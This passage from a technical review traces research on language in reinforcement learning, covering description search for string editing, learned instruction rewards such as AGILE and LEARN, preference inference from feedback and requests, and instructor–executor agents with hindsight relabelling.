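|---|---|---|---|---|
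| "change last to m u if consonant" | prompters | promptermu | promptemu | promptemu |
| "drop last two and add n l" | initials | initianl | initialnl | initialnl |
| add an e after any letter that is "preceded by a g" | rag | rag | rage | rage |
| "change all o to u n" | regulation | regulatiunn | regulatinun | regulatiunn |

In the last row, the interpreter failed to follow a correct description. The annotator wrote "replace every o with u n", and the program found a description with the same meaning, but the interpreter put the letters in the wrong order. The first three rows are stranger because the description is wrong but the output is right. The rule for "initials" was to replace a final consonant with "nl", which removes one letter. The program generated a description that called for removing two letters, but it removed only one.

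None of these three descriptions fits all five examples. "Drop last two and add n l" would turn "ladylike" into "ladylinl", but in the examples "ladylike" does not change. The program still ranked this description first among its 100 candidates.

The program's rule was sometimes correct even when it differed from the annotator's. For the worker who had written only "e", the program supplied a correct rule, which was to replace each e and the letter after it with q. In another task, the annotator's rule applied to words that begin with a consonant and then a vowel, while the program's applied to any word whose second letter is a vowel. The two rules would give different results for "aardvark", but both fit all the examples, so the data could not settle which was right.

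### What the search selects for

These mismatches arise because the method compares candidate descriptions only by L(f(x; η*, w), y), the loss of the interpreter's outputs. Two descriptions that lead f to the same outputs have the same loss, even if a person would take one to mean "remove one letter" and the other to mean "remove two". A false description beats a true one whenever the interpreter's outputs for the false one fit the examples better. In the treasure hunt, the method instead compares descriptions by reward, which depends on where the agent digs after receiving each one.

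Human meaning influences the method before the search, during training. The interpretation model learns from descriptions that mostly suit their tasks, so its interpretations are roughly right. The proposal model learns to imitate those descriptions, so its suggestions resemble what people write. This ties words to their usual meanings more firmly than policy sketches do. But it ensures only that the interpretation model is correct on average. The search then selects individual descriptions that work well with that model, and a wrong interpretation that happens to fit the examples scores as well as a correct one.

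A larger search also makes such accidents more likely. Suppose the interpreter misreads one wrong description in 100 in a way that fits all five examples. Among 100 wrong candidates, there is then a 63% chance of at least one such misreading. A true description may still score higher, and the rise from 66% to 80% shows that the larger search helped. Andreas and colleagues measured only the outputs, so it is unknown whether the larger search also made the descriptions more accurate.

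This may be why the treasure hunts produced better text. Their rules are little more than a landmark and a direction, and an agent that misreads either one digs in the wrong square. Andreas and colleagues also swapped landmark names within the training descriptions, so the agent saw the same phrase with many different landmarks. Probably far fewer misreadings lead to the treasure on every map than produce the right answer to a yes-or-no question about a picture.

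### Later attempts to measure agreement

A more direct test would be to have people judge the inferred rules. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested newer models this way in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to another grid. The models had to give both an answer and the rule in words. The researchers then classified each rule by hand as the intended one, an unintended one that also fits the examples, or incorrect.

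OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles when it received the grids as numbers and could run code, slightly more than the 73% that people solved from pictures. But about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people, although the team could not classify roughly a fifth of the human rules behind correct answers. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to return the second smallest of the least frequent values, which gave the right answer because the colours were coded as numbers.

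In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the answer followed the stated rule, probably partly because a single model wrote both, so no separate search could reward a misreading. The problem, unlike in string editing, was that the stated rule was not always the one the puzzle designers intended. Even when the answer fit the rule, the model may not have used that rule to reach it. When the models worked from pictures, they also sometimes stated the intended rule but gave the wrong answer. On these puzzles, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% but produced the right grid for only 29%.

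*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) scored rules and actions separately in a text game that resembles the treasure hunt. The player reads accounts of earlier adventures and must work out which weapon defeats which kind of guardian, then fetch the right weapon and use it. The accounts always contain enough information to recover the hidden rule, which removes the "aardvark" problem. People beat the strongest model by 13% on efficient success and by 30% on stating the rule. The size of these gaps is uncertain, because only seven people took part and the models included lighter ones such as GPT-5.4-mini. But the gap was wider for stating the rule than for acting on it, so success alone again overstates how good the descriptions are.

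A description is easier to check when its terms have a fixed meaning. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (2024) gives examples of rules for reinforcement learning agents in a simple communication game, such as "I should choose action 1 when observation is 1". Anyone with a record of the game can check whether the agent followed that rule. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) searches over "mental programs", which combine natural language with code. A computer can execute the code exactly, and in string editing, exact execution scored 14 points higher than a learned interpreter. Across a range of reasoning problems, the mental-program model matched human behaviour better than models built for each experiment, while large language models on their own did not reproduce that behaviour. The method still assumes that someone could state the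 right hypothesis in clear English.

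## Learning a reward from what people say, 2018–2022

A search over descriptions works only if something scores the results. The treasure hunt game rewarded digging in the right square, but most instructions come without a score. "Build an L from the red blocks" is easy to say but hard to check, because the checking program has to accept an L in any position and orientation and ignore any blue blocks. Each new instruction would also need its own program. From 2018, researchers tried to learn the check instead, at first from examples of finished tasks and later from people's comments and requests. Comments and requests raised a further problem, because what a speaker asks for on one occasion may differ from what they want in general.

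### Recognising a finished task

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced AGILE, a method that trains a policy and a reward model together. The policy receives an instruction c and acts on it. The reward model receives the same instruction and a picture of the state s, and estimates the probability D(c,s) that s satisfies c. The policy gets a reward of 1 at every step where D(c,s) is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

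The reward model learns from two sets of examples. Experts supply finished states, each paired with its instruction, and don't have to show how they got there. The policy supplies the states it passes through while attempting an instruction, and these count as failures. Training lowers the loss

L = E_expert[−log D(c,s)] + E_policy[−log(1 − D(c,s))]

which is small when D is near 1 for the experts' states and near 0 for the policy's.

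As the policy improves, the "failure" label is wrong more often. If the agent finishes an L eight steps into a 30-step episode and leaves it alone, 22 of its 30 states show a correct L but are labeled failures. The loss is lowest when D equals p/(p + q), where p is how often a state appears among the experts' examples and q is how often it appears among the policy's. An agent that keeps building its L in the same corner can push q above p for that L. D then drops below 0.5, and the agent gets no reward for a correct L.

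Bahdanau and colleagues therefore added a filter. Before each update, it ranks the policy's states by D and discards the highest-scoring ones, which are most likely to be correct. The best setting discarded 75% of them. When the filter discarded fewer, learning started faster, but performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps. Discarding too many is also harmful, because it removes wrong states with high scores, which the reward model needs as training examples.

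The test world was a five-by-five grid of coloured circles, triangles and squares, which the agent could pick up and put down. The first task had 990 instructions, such as to put a red circle north of a blue square, written in a formal notation instead of English. Bahdanau and colleagues defined "north of" as directly above and touching. They programmed this rule as the true reward for a comparison agent, while AGILE had to infer it from the examples.

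AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes and learned the task more easily than an agent with the true reward. That agent caught up, reaching 99.9%, only when it was also trained to predict whether a reward was coming. During the first 20 million steps, AGILE's learned reward had a false positive rate of 20–50%, and Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that these easy early rewards helped by acting as a curriculum.

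In one of several tests of whether the reward model had learned what the instructions meant, 10% of the instructions were left out of training, and the agent did as well on those as on the rest. However, the held-out instructions contained only familiar words. The networks also had a separate module for each word, connected according to the instruction's grammar, which made new combinations easier. A network that read the instruction as a sequence did nearly as well on the full set, at 97.5%, but the held-out result applies only to the modular networks.

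In another test, Bahdanau and colleagues made the red squares impossible to move. Success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52% because the agent kept trying to carry the squares. The researchers then froze the reward model and trained only the policy, and success rose to 69.3%. The reward model could still recognise a correct result in the changed world, even though the policy's old way of producing one no longer worked.

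The last task was closest to the original problem, because nobody wrote a reward function for it. Its 36 instructions named arrangements such as a line, a circle or a snake, sometimes with a colour, and about 390 million states would satisfy one of them. AGILE was trained on 100,000 of these states. People judged the final states of 200 episodes and found 58% correct. The agent built the right arrangement 92% of the time when the grid held only the four blocks it needed, and 24% of the time when four blocks of another colour were in the way. According to Bahdanau and colleagues, in these cases it usually tried to build the right shape but got stuck. Most of the failures therefore seem to be in carrying out the instructions rather than in understanding them.

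AGILE needs many examples. On the first task, it reached about 60% with 8,000 finished states and did best with more than 100,000. Later methods reduced this need by having large pretrained models write or score the reward.

### Rewarding progress with a sentence

AGILE's reward is meant for finished tasks, so a long task can still leave the agent without guidance for most of an episode. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Goyal, Niekum and Mooney used sentences to reward progress. Their network, LEARN, estimates how well a sentence fits the actions an agent has taken so far. They tested it in Montezuma's Revenge, the game in which Kaplan and colleagues had rewarded an agent for completing commands.

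LEARN reduces an episode to a list f of 18 numbers, each giving the share of time the agent has spent on one of the 18 possible actions. An agent that has walked left for 60 steps, jumped left for 30 and stood still for 10 has the values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for those actions and zeros for the other 15. The network takes f and the sentence as input and outputs the probability p_R that they are related and the probability p_U that they are not.

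Goyal and colleagues cut recordings of people playing the game into three-second clips and paid crowd workers to write an instruction for each. The 6,870 instructions they kept include "wait" and "ladder dwon and running this away". From the clips and instructions they built 160,000 training pairs. Matching pairs combined a clip's actions with its own instruction. Mismatched pairs combined a clip's actions with an instruction for another clip, or its instruction with random action frequencies.

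The difference φ(f) = p_R − p_U lies between −1 and 1, and the extra reward at step t is

R_lang = γφ(f_t) − φ(f_{t−1})

multiplied by a constant that sets its weight against the game's own reward. This is the safe form of reward shaping from the treasure hunt, with φ as the score for how promising the situation looks. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known shaping failures to added rewards that lack this form. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can change which policy is best, unless one knows more about the task. Goyal and colleagues extended the guarantee to their case, where φ depends on the agent's past actions instead of its current state.

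The experiments used 15 tasks, each a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal, with a reward of 1 for arriving. Workers wrote three descriptions of each route. After 500,000 steps, agents with the language reward had completed 1,529 episodes on average, compared with 903 for agents without it. These figures give a gain of 69%, although the paper reports 60%. Language made learning significantly faster in 11 of the 15 tasks and slower in one.

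### When the wrong behaviour matches the words

A list of action frequencies doesn't record where the agent was or in what order it acted. Given the instruction "Jump over the skull while going to the left", an agent that hops left along an empty ledge produces the same frequencies as one that clears the skull, so it earns the same extra reward.

Suppose that hopping raises φ from −0.2 to 0.6. With γ close to 1, the agent gains about 0.8. If the route to the goal continues up a ladder, and climbing brings φ back down to 0, the agent loses about 0.6. An agent that has never reached the goal has experienced only that hopping brings reward and climbing takes it away. Ng and colleagues' guarantee is that the best policy stays the same, with no limit on how long an agent takes to find it.

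The task where language slowed learning had descriptions such as "Jump once then down". The reward for that sentence had a correlation of only 0.07 with the jump action, but 0.51 with moving left, which the sentence doesn't mention. Goyal and colleagues think the network struggled with "jump" because players usually jump while moving sideways, and people use the same word for every kind of jump.

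The reward can also mislead the agent when the network accurately matches its actions to an incomplete description. Three workers described a route that went left, under some skulls and down a ladder. Two mentioned the ladder, and their descriptions sped up learning. The third wrote only "move to the left and go under the skulls", so the network gave less reward the more the agent moved down, and learning did not improve significantly. In *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023) replaced the action frequencies with video frames, which preserve order and surroundings, and raised the number of completed episodes from about 1,500 to about 1,760.

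Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, argued that language rewards had looked useful mainly because researchers compared them with weak agents. Goyal and colleagues' comparison agent had no special means of exploring. Huang and colleagues gave theirs a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, then tested whether adding language rewards improved it. They used both a learned reward model, trained on 5,000 annotated clips, and simulated ones that compared the agent's behaviour with known correct routes. With the simulated models, they could choose exactly which mistakes the reward would contain. The speed score in the table is higher when the agent succeeds earlier and more often.

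| Rewards added to the game's own | Runs that succeeded | Speed score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | none |
| Language, exact matches only | 100% | 0.29 |
| Exploration bonus | 100% | 0.55 |
| Exploration bonus and language, exact matches only | 100% | 0.61 |
| Exploration bonus and language, partial matches in the right order | 73% | 0.18 |
| Exploration bonus and language, partial matches in any order | 17% | 0.05 |
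| Exploration bonus and learned language reward | 17% | 0.07 |

Even a flawless language reward added little to the exploration bonus, and rewards for partial matches seriously hurt performance. When the reward ignored the order of the instructions, the agent kept earning reward for the last one, which was to leave through a door close to where it started. The door was locked, and the key was at the other end of the route. In one room, the agent without language also found a shortcut that the instructions left out, jumping off a ledge instead of climbing down the ladder.

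The experiment covers three rooms of one game, and the language reward sped up learning in the easiest one. But the results weaken the case for LEARN, whose gains might have been much smaller if the baseline agent had explored well. They also contrast with AGILE, where early false positives seemed to help. A likely reason is that AGILE's reward model kept training on the states the policy was reaching, so a mistaken reward could disappear once the agent began to exploit it, while LEARN's network stays fixed as the agent learns.

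### Learning preferences from free comments

AGILE and LEARN treat the instruction as a complete description of the goal, but people often say only part of what they want. Someone who finds a cleaning robot charging in the kitchen may tell it that it should have charged in the living room, or that they don't like having it in the kitchen. The first remark identifies a better action, while the second expresses a general preference that also applies when the robot is in the kitchen for another reason.

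Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, tried to learn rewards from remarks of any kind. They paired people for a game in which one player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes. Only the other player, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth, between −10 and 10. After each round, the teacher could type whatever they liked. The 104 pairs played ten rounds each. Teachers praised or criticised the last attempt in 63% of rounds and described the shapes in 34%. They said what the learner should have done in only 6%.

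The program models the value of an action as a weighted sum of its features, R = w·φ, and estimates the weights w from the tone of each remark. A standard tool scores the tone as a number ζ, which is positive for approval. The type of remark determines which features f it refers to. Praise refers to whatever the robot has just collected, "Top left would have been better" to the shapes in that corner, and "I think Yellow is bad" to yellow shapes. The program then adjusts w to bring f·w closer to ζ.

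If the robot has collected three pink squares and one blue circle, and the teacher writes "Good job", the estimated reward for pink squares rises three times as much as the one for blue circles. The blue circle gets some credit even if the teacher was pleased in spite of it, and the error remains until later remarks correct it.

One version of the program used only the literal content of the remarks. A "pragmatic" version also assumed that anything a teacher names without judging it, as in "pink circles", is probably good, and that anything the teacher leaves out is probably not worth collecting. A third version, a small neural network, learned from the earlier conversations to predict the weights directly. With new human teachers, the literal version averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic version 42.8%. Human learners had averaged 44.3%, but they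 saw their score after every round.

The pragmatic assumptions suit a game in which people talk only about what to pick up. In other settings, silence is harder to interpret. In the treasure hunt, the second assumption would make the agent avoid the flower bed that its owner forgot to mention, as the owner wants, but it would also make the agent avoid the grass.

### Learning preferences from a request

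A request for a single action also contains evidence about preferences. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied this in a flight-booking game. One player has secret preferences over eight features, including price, airline and number of stops. This player sees three flights and describes the one they want to an assistant. More sets of three follow, and the assistant earns more for each flight it books correctly without asking again, so both players gain if the early messages reveal preferences that apply to later sets. Some players wrote messages like "i like the flight that is $64", which doesn't help with other sets. Others wrote messages like "anything but american", which does.

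Lin and colleagues modelled the probability that a person with preferences θ says u as a mixture of two motives:

p(u|θ) = α p_action(u|θ) + (1 − α) p_reward(u|θ)

The first term is the probability of saying u to get the best flight on offer, and the second is the probability of saying u to describe θ. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5. Given a message, the program uses Bayes' rule to infer preferences, giving more weight to those that would have made the message likely.

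The test of the inferred preferences used 1,000 random new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The full model picked the best flight in 59.1% of sets, compared with 52.8% for a model that used only the choice of flight and 57.8% for one that used only the description of preferences. Adding the choice to the description improved accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, so most of the usable information was in the wording. The full model did about as well as a program that knew three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest. Some of its errors arose because it correctly identified the flight the person meant only 74% of the time.

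A simplified case shows how an inferred preference can lead to a different action from the literal request. A traveller can take a JetBlue flight for $220 or an otherwise identical Delta flight for $200, and says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The program doesn't know how much the traveller values flying JetBlue over Delta, and considers −$150, −$90, −$30, $30, $90 and $150 equally likely. Paying $20 more for JetBlue makes sense only if that value is above $20, which leaves $30, $90 and $150, with an average of $90.

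The next week, JetBlue costs $340 and Delta still costs $200. A program that treats the request as a standing instruction books JetBlue, while one that has inferred the preference books Delta, because it estimates that JetBlue is worth an extra $90 to the traveller and the ticket costs an extra $140. Choosing Delta leaves the traveller $110 better off if JetBlue's true extra value is $30, $50 better off if it is $90, and $10 worse off if it is $150. On average, Delta is the better choice by $50.

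The inference can go wrong if the program has not considered the real reason for the request. For example, if the traveller's employer insists on JetBlue, the literal program makes the right booking. The games avoid this problem because experimenters assigned the preferences from a fixed list of features. This let them measure how well a program recovered the preferences, but it also meant nobody in the game could care about anything missing from the list.

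Wording matters when several reasons could explain the same choice. If the JetBlue flight had also left later in the day, choosing it could equally reflect a preference for late flights. The main evidence that the airline mattered would be that the traveller named it. Even that evidence is uncertain because, as Lin and colleagues point out, someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue or may just be identifying a flight that is good for other reasons.

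### Whether to instruct or describe

The traveller could have avoided the guesswork by saying "JetBlue is worth about $90 to me". Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, analysed when a description like this teaches more than an instruction. In their game, a guide advises tourists who pick mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of its colour (green 2, red 0, blue −2) and its texture (spotted 1, solid 0, striped −1). Each patch holds three of the nine possible kinds, and the tourist takes one. The guide sees the first patch but none of the later ones. If the tourist visits H patches in all, the average value of a piece of advice is

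U = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future

With a single patch, no statement works better than an instruction to take the best mushroom in it. Even the best instruction is weak for later patches, because a given kind of mushroom appears in only a third of them, and a tourist who follows instructions literally picks at random when it is missing. "Take the spotted green one" refers to the most valuable kind, worth 3, but such a tourist would average only 0.75 per later patch. "Green is worth 2" helps in the 76% of patches that have a green mushroom, and the average is about 1.3.

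The 99 participants adapted their advice in much this way, mostly giving instructions to tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions to those with two or four. Sumers and colleagues then had programs learn from this advice and choose mushrooms in new patches, where perfect choices would average 1.75. A program that took the advice literally averaged 0.79. Another averaged 0.94 by inferring which mushroom values, and how many patches, would have led a guide to give that advice.

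Inferring the guide's reasons raised the average by 0.42 with instructions but lowered it by 0.07 with descriptions. The method assumes that the guide cares only about results and will exaggerate when it helps, for example by claiming that spots are worth 2. The participants almost always gave the true value, so a program that took their descriptions as true would have done better.

Literal obedience was also a drawback when the learner could gather its own evidence. In a final simulation, learners received advice and then made 25 choices, seeing the value of each mushroom they took. In 57% of cases, the instruction named a kind that was not the best of the nine, often presumably because the best was missing from the first patch. A literal learner told to take solid green mushrooms, worth 2, kept taking them even after its own experience suggested that spotted green ones, worth 3, were better.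 Over the 25 choices, literal learners fell an average of 10.23 points short of perfect play, compared with 9.55 for learners that inferred the guide's reasons and 12.14 for learners without advice.

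## Agents that write instructions for themselves, 2019

In these experiments the advice came from people. The agent in the 2017 treasure hunt supplied its own description but kept the same one for the whole task. Longer tasks need a different instruction at each stage. In a strategy game, for example, an order to attack is useless until someone has mined the resources for an army. In 2019, two research groups built agents that choose a new instruction for themselves every few moves. One group used a computer program to define what the sentences meant, and the other recorded people giving and following orders.

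### Instructor and executor

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* classes both agents as latent language policies and gives a common notation for them. The instructor samples a message m from a distribution I(m|o) that depends on the observation o. The executor receives the message along with the observation and samples an action a from E(a|m,o). Summing over all possible messages gives the policy of the whole agent:

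π(a|o) = Σₘ I(m|o) E(a|m,o)

Suppose that in some position the instructor sends "build a dragon" with probability 0.7 and "attack" with probability 0.3. If the executor starts building a dragon with probability 0.9 after the first message and 0.1 after the second, the agent starts building one with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

Nothing in this formula requires the words to have their usual meaning. If the instructor swapped "attack" and "build a dragon", and the executor swapped its responses to match, every action would keep its probability. The usual meaning must come from another source, and the two 2019 systems differ most in what that source is.

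### Pushing coloured balls

In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) built a simulated world in which an agent pushes objects around. The standard version has five balls of different colours. The agent picks a ball and one of eight directions, so it has 40 possible actions.

A program generates the instructions as questions, such as "There is a red ball; are there any matte cyan sphere right of it?" The executor must make the answer yes. Each question comes with a small program that works out the answer from the positions of the balls. A ball counts as right of another if it is close enough and lies within a set angle of due right.

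Let Ψ(s,g) be 1 if sentence g is true in state s, and 0 otherwise. The executor earns a reward of 1 for a push that changes Ψ(s,g) from 0 to 1, and nothing if the sentence was already true.

Rewards are still sparse because most pushes by an untrained executor do not make the requested sentence true, but they often make some other sentence true. Jiang and colleagues used this in a technique they call hindsight instruction relabelling. It extends hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method that treats the state a failed attempt reached as if it had been the goal.

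In Jiang and colleagues' own example, the instruction g is to have a cyan ball to the right of the red one. The agent pushes, and the cyan ball ends up behind the green ball instead. The agent's memory stores the push as

(s, a, g, 0, s′)

where s and s′ are the states before and after the push, a is the push and 0 is the reward. The program then looks for sentences that were false in s and are true in s′. It finds g′, which asks whether there is a cyan ball behind the green one, and adds a second record:

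(s, a, g′, 1, s′)

The second record is as accurate as the first, since the balls would have moved the same way whatever the instruction was. The executor learns a function Q(s,a,g) that predicts how well action a will turn out in state s under instruction g. It learns this function through a form of Q-learning, which can use records from any source, including attempts to follow a different instruction. Training on the second record raises Q(s,a,g′), so the executor becomes more likely to make this push when it next receives g′.

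Earlier pushes may have helped to produce a result, so for each push the program also picks up to four later moments when some sentence became true, and stores the push under that sentence with a discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, a push made three steps earlier gets 0.9³, or about 0.73. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually not the correct discounted value, but found it good enough to learn from. Without relabelling, the executor did much worse.

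The program checks every relabelled sentence, so the executor learns only from sentences that are true of what it did. In a version where the agent sees only a picture, whenever a push moves an object, the memory also stores that push labelled with only the object's name, with a reward of 1. This helped the executor learn which object was which, but it also made a name such as "large rubber red ball" work as an order to move that object.

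### Sentences compared with other codes

Jiang and colleagues used synonyms and rephrasings to expand 600 instructions to more than 10,000. They then tested whether it mattered that the executor received the instructions as sentences.

Jiang and colleagues compared sentences with a one-hot encoding, which gives each instruction its own entry in a table of learned numbers. With 600 entries, the one-hot encoding worked at least as well as sentences. They then gave each instruction up to 20 interchangeable entries, much as one request can have many phrasings, and performance fell sharply. The executor has to learn each of these entries separately. When it receives sentences instead, the phrasings share most of their words, and adding more phrasings sped up learning.

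Another encoding recorded only how often each word occurred, not the word order. With it, the executor learned faster at first but levelled off at about eight completed instructions per episode of 100 pushes. It could not distinguish a request to put the red ball right of the cyan one from the opposite request, because both contain the same words.

The last alternative was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a list of numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructed every sentence perfectly, so the numbers contained all the information in the words. The table compares the two representations by the number of instructions completed per episode. Jiang and colleagues held back a random 30% of the 600 instructions for the first pair of columns, and every instruction with the word "red" in its first half for the second pair.

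| Executor's input | Random split, trained | Random split, held back | "Red" split, trained | "Red" split, held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 21.5 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 8.1 |
| Autoencoder's numbers | 6.3 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| None (random agent) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In the harder test, the executor's training included "red" only in the second half of a sentence, as in a request to put something beside the red ball. With "red" in the first half, it still completed 8.1 instructions per episode, far more than chance but 60% fewer than on the instructions it had trained on. Much of what it had learned about the word was therefore tied to the word's position in the sentence.

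Jiang and colleagues concluded that the compositional structure of language, in which the same words recur in different combinations, is critical for learning. The one-hot comparison supports this well, but the autoencoder comparison is less clear. The network that read the sentences was trained along with the executor, whereas the autoencoder was trained beforehand to reproduce sentences, and the numbers it produced for them seem to have stayed fixed. The autoencoder may have done worse partly because those numbers were never adapted to pushing balls.

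### An instructor over a frozen executor

Jiang and colleagues trained an instructor only after the executor had finished learning. The instructor picked one of 80 sentences, the executor made five pushes, and the instructor picked again. The instructor therefore chose among 80 options instead of about 100 million possible sequences of five pushes.

The instructor's tasks were to arrange the balls to satisfy a list of relations, line them up by colour, or sort four of them around the fifth. The reward was −10 at every step until the whole arrangement was right. The agent learned all three tasks from the positions of the balls and also from pictures. An agent without an instructor learned two of them from positions and none from pictures. Option-critic, which discovers its own subtasks, failed. So did a method whose instructor gives target positions instead of sentences.

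These comparisons include the executor's training steps but not its extra supervision. The executor was trained with a program that could check hundreds of statements about which ball was next to which, and the instructor's tasks are made up of such statements. The arrangement task has ten, including "red ball to the right of purple ball", but only six are different because some repeat others in reverse. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions gave the agent a lot of predefined structure.

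They also tried the method in the crafting game used to test policy sketches, where it needed much less experience than policy sketches did. That result isn't evidence that language helps, because each subtask had its own network, as with policy sketches, and the agent also received a reward for completing each subtask.

Jiang and colleagues froze the executor while the instructor learned, and they mention training the two together only as a possible next step. Because the task reward never changes the executor's weights, the executor still interprets each sentence the same way after the instructor has trained for millions of steps. A single executor could therefore serve all three tasks.

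The instructor has no such protection. It learns how much reward follows each of the 80 sentences, and it would learn equally well if they were replaced with the numbers 1 to 80. As in the 2017 search over descriptions, a sentence becomes a good choice if the executor interprets it wrongly in a way that increases reward. The instructor can also choose a sentence for the side effects of the first few pushes, since it moves on after five pushes whether or not the sentence has become true.

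Jiang and colleagues argue that failures are easier to recognise and diagnose when the instructor's actions are sentences. But they judged the instructor by its reward, not by whether its sentences named relations that the task still needed. In an appendix, on a task with objects of several shapes, they replaced the instructor's fixed list of sentences with a network that generates its own. The network did about as well as a fixed list but tended to leave out some kinds of sentences.

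### Relabelling without a perfect observer

Hindsight relabelling depended on a program with access to every ball's position. Jiang and colleagues suggested that an image-captioning model could replace this program for real robots. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) explains that this is hard because several instructions, such as "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow", can fit the same result, and no known rule turns a state into an instruction that the state satisfies.

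In *HIGhER*, Cideron and Seurin (2019) had the agent learn the relabeling rule from its own successes. Each completed instruction provides an example of a state and a sentence that fits it, and a network learns from these examples to label the failures. The agent must succeed occasionally before it can learn to relabel, but large pretrained models remove this requirement. In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model writes the new instructions.

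Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, applied relabelling to a robot arm. Its policy was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The usual training method has the robot attempt an instruction several times and scores each attempt by

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

where R is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If all eight attempts in a group fail, every A is zero and the robot learns nothing. Xu and colleagues show a video of one failed attempt to a vision-language model, which names what the robot did or answers "Nothing". The model then judges all eight attempts by the new instruction. If the robot was supposed to put a green container in a bowl, and in two of the eight attempts it put a roll of tape there, the instruction becomes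 "put the tape in the bowl". Those two attempts now score about 1.7 and the others about −0.6.

With relabelling, the robot's success rate on the green container task rose from zero to 56% after 160 attempts, compared with 22% without it. Before this training, the robot often grabbed the tape whatever the instruction was. Relabelling gave it examples that paired the word "tape" with grabbing the tape, so it could learn to do something else when the instruction used other words.

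A further test in simulation shows that the meaning of the new labels mattered. Relabelling raised success at closing a microwave from 0% to 94%. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among the groups but kept the same movements and scores, success was 0%.

### Two people playing one side of a game

In *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (2019), Hu, Gong and colleagues took the meaning of instructions directly from people. They adapted MiniRTS, a strategy game in which each side mines resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's base. Spearmen are effective against cavalry, cavalry against swordmen, and swordmen against spearmen. Among the army units, only archers can reliably defeat dragons. Much of the map is hidden, so players have to scout before choosing what to build.

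Two people played as a team against a computer opponent. One typed orders but could not move any units. The other controlled the units and was supposed to carry out the orders rather than try to win. The person giving orders could warn a partner who ignored orders. Hu and colleagues also used scripts to check whether new players followed orders, for example by looking for a barracks after an order to build one, and excluded anyone who had not reached the required standard within five games.

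The dataset contains 5,392 games with 76,045 instructions, about 14 per game, and each instruction led to roughly seven actions. The most common instruction was "Attack.", which people typed 527 times. Others were harder to interpret, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south".

Hu and colleagues trained both parts of their agent by behaviour cloning, which means copying recorded human choices. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* summarises the objective as

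max Σ [log I(m|o) + log E(a|m,o)]

where the sum runs over recorded observations o, instructions m and actions a. The instructor learns to give the order that a person gave in that position, and the executor learns to do what a person did after receiving it. Swapping "attack" and "build a dragon" in both networks would still leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, but now it would make both terms worse, because neither network would match the recordings. This ties the words to human use on both sides. Jiang and colleagues tied them down only for the executor.

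Another instructor can therefore take over if it uses words in their ordinary sense. In *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a later MiniRTS executor received instructions from a pretrained language model on which units to build.

### What the words added

The instructor in the main experiment chose from the 500 most frequent instructions and decided at each moment whether to issue a new one. The executor received the five latest instructions, because orders such as "keep scouting" stay in force after the next one arrives. When it received only the latest instruction, its win rate fell by five points.

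The opponent in these tests was an agent that copied human actions without instructions. In the table, prediction error measures how poorly each executor predicted human actions, so lower is better.

| How the executor received instructions | Wins | Losses | Draws | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% | 3.15 |
| One code per instruction (one-hot) | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% | 3.05 |
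| Words without their order | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% | 2.89 |
| Words in order | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% | 2.88 |

The full agent won 57.9% of its games and lost 30.5%. Its win rate was 16.7 points higher than that of the agent without instructions. About half of this gain remains when the executor receives each instruction as a one-hot code. These codes make "build 2 archers" and "build 3 archers" as unrelated as any other pair of instructions, so that half comes from dividing the work and learning from people's plans. The other half comes from the executor using the words inside each instruction.

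Words help because many instructions in the dataset are rare. The 76,045 instructions include 50,669 different ones, so at least 25,000 occurred only once. A network cannot learn a separate code for an instruction from a single example, and Hu and colleagues gave all rare instructions the same "unknown" code. But the dataset has only 5,007 different words, which occur almost 100 times each on average. An executor that has learned "retreat" and "south" from other instructions therefore has some chance of following a new instruction that combines them.

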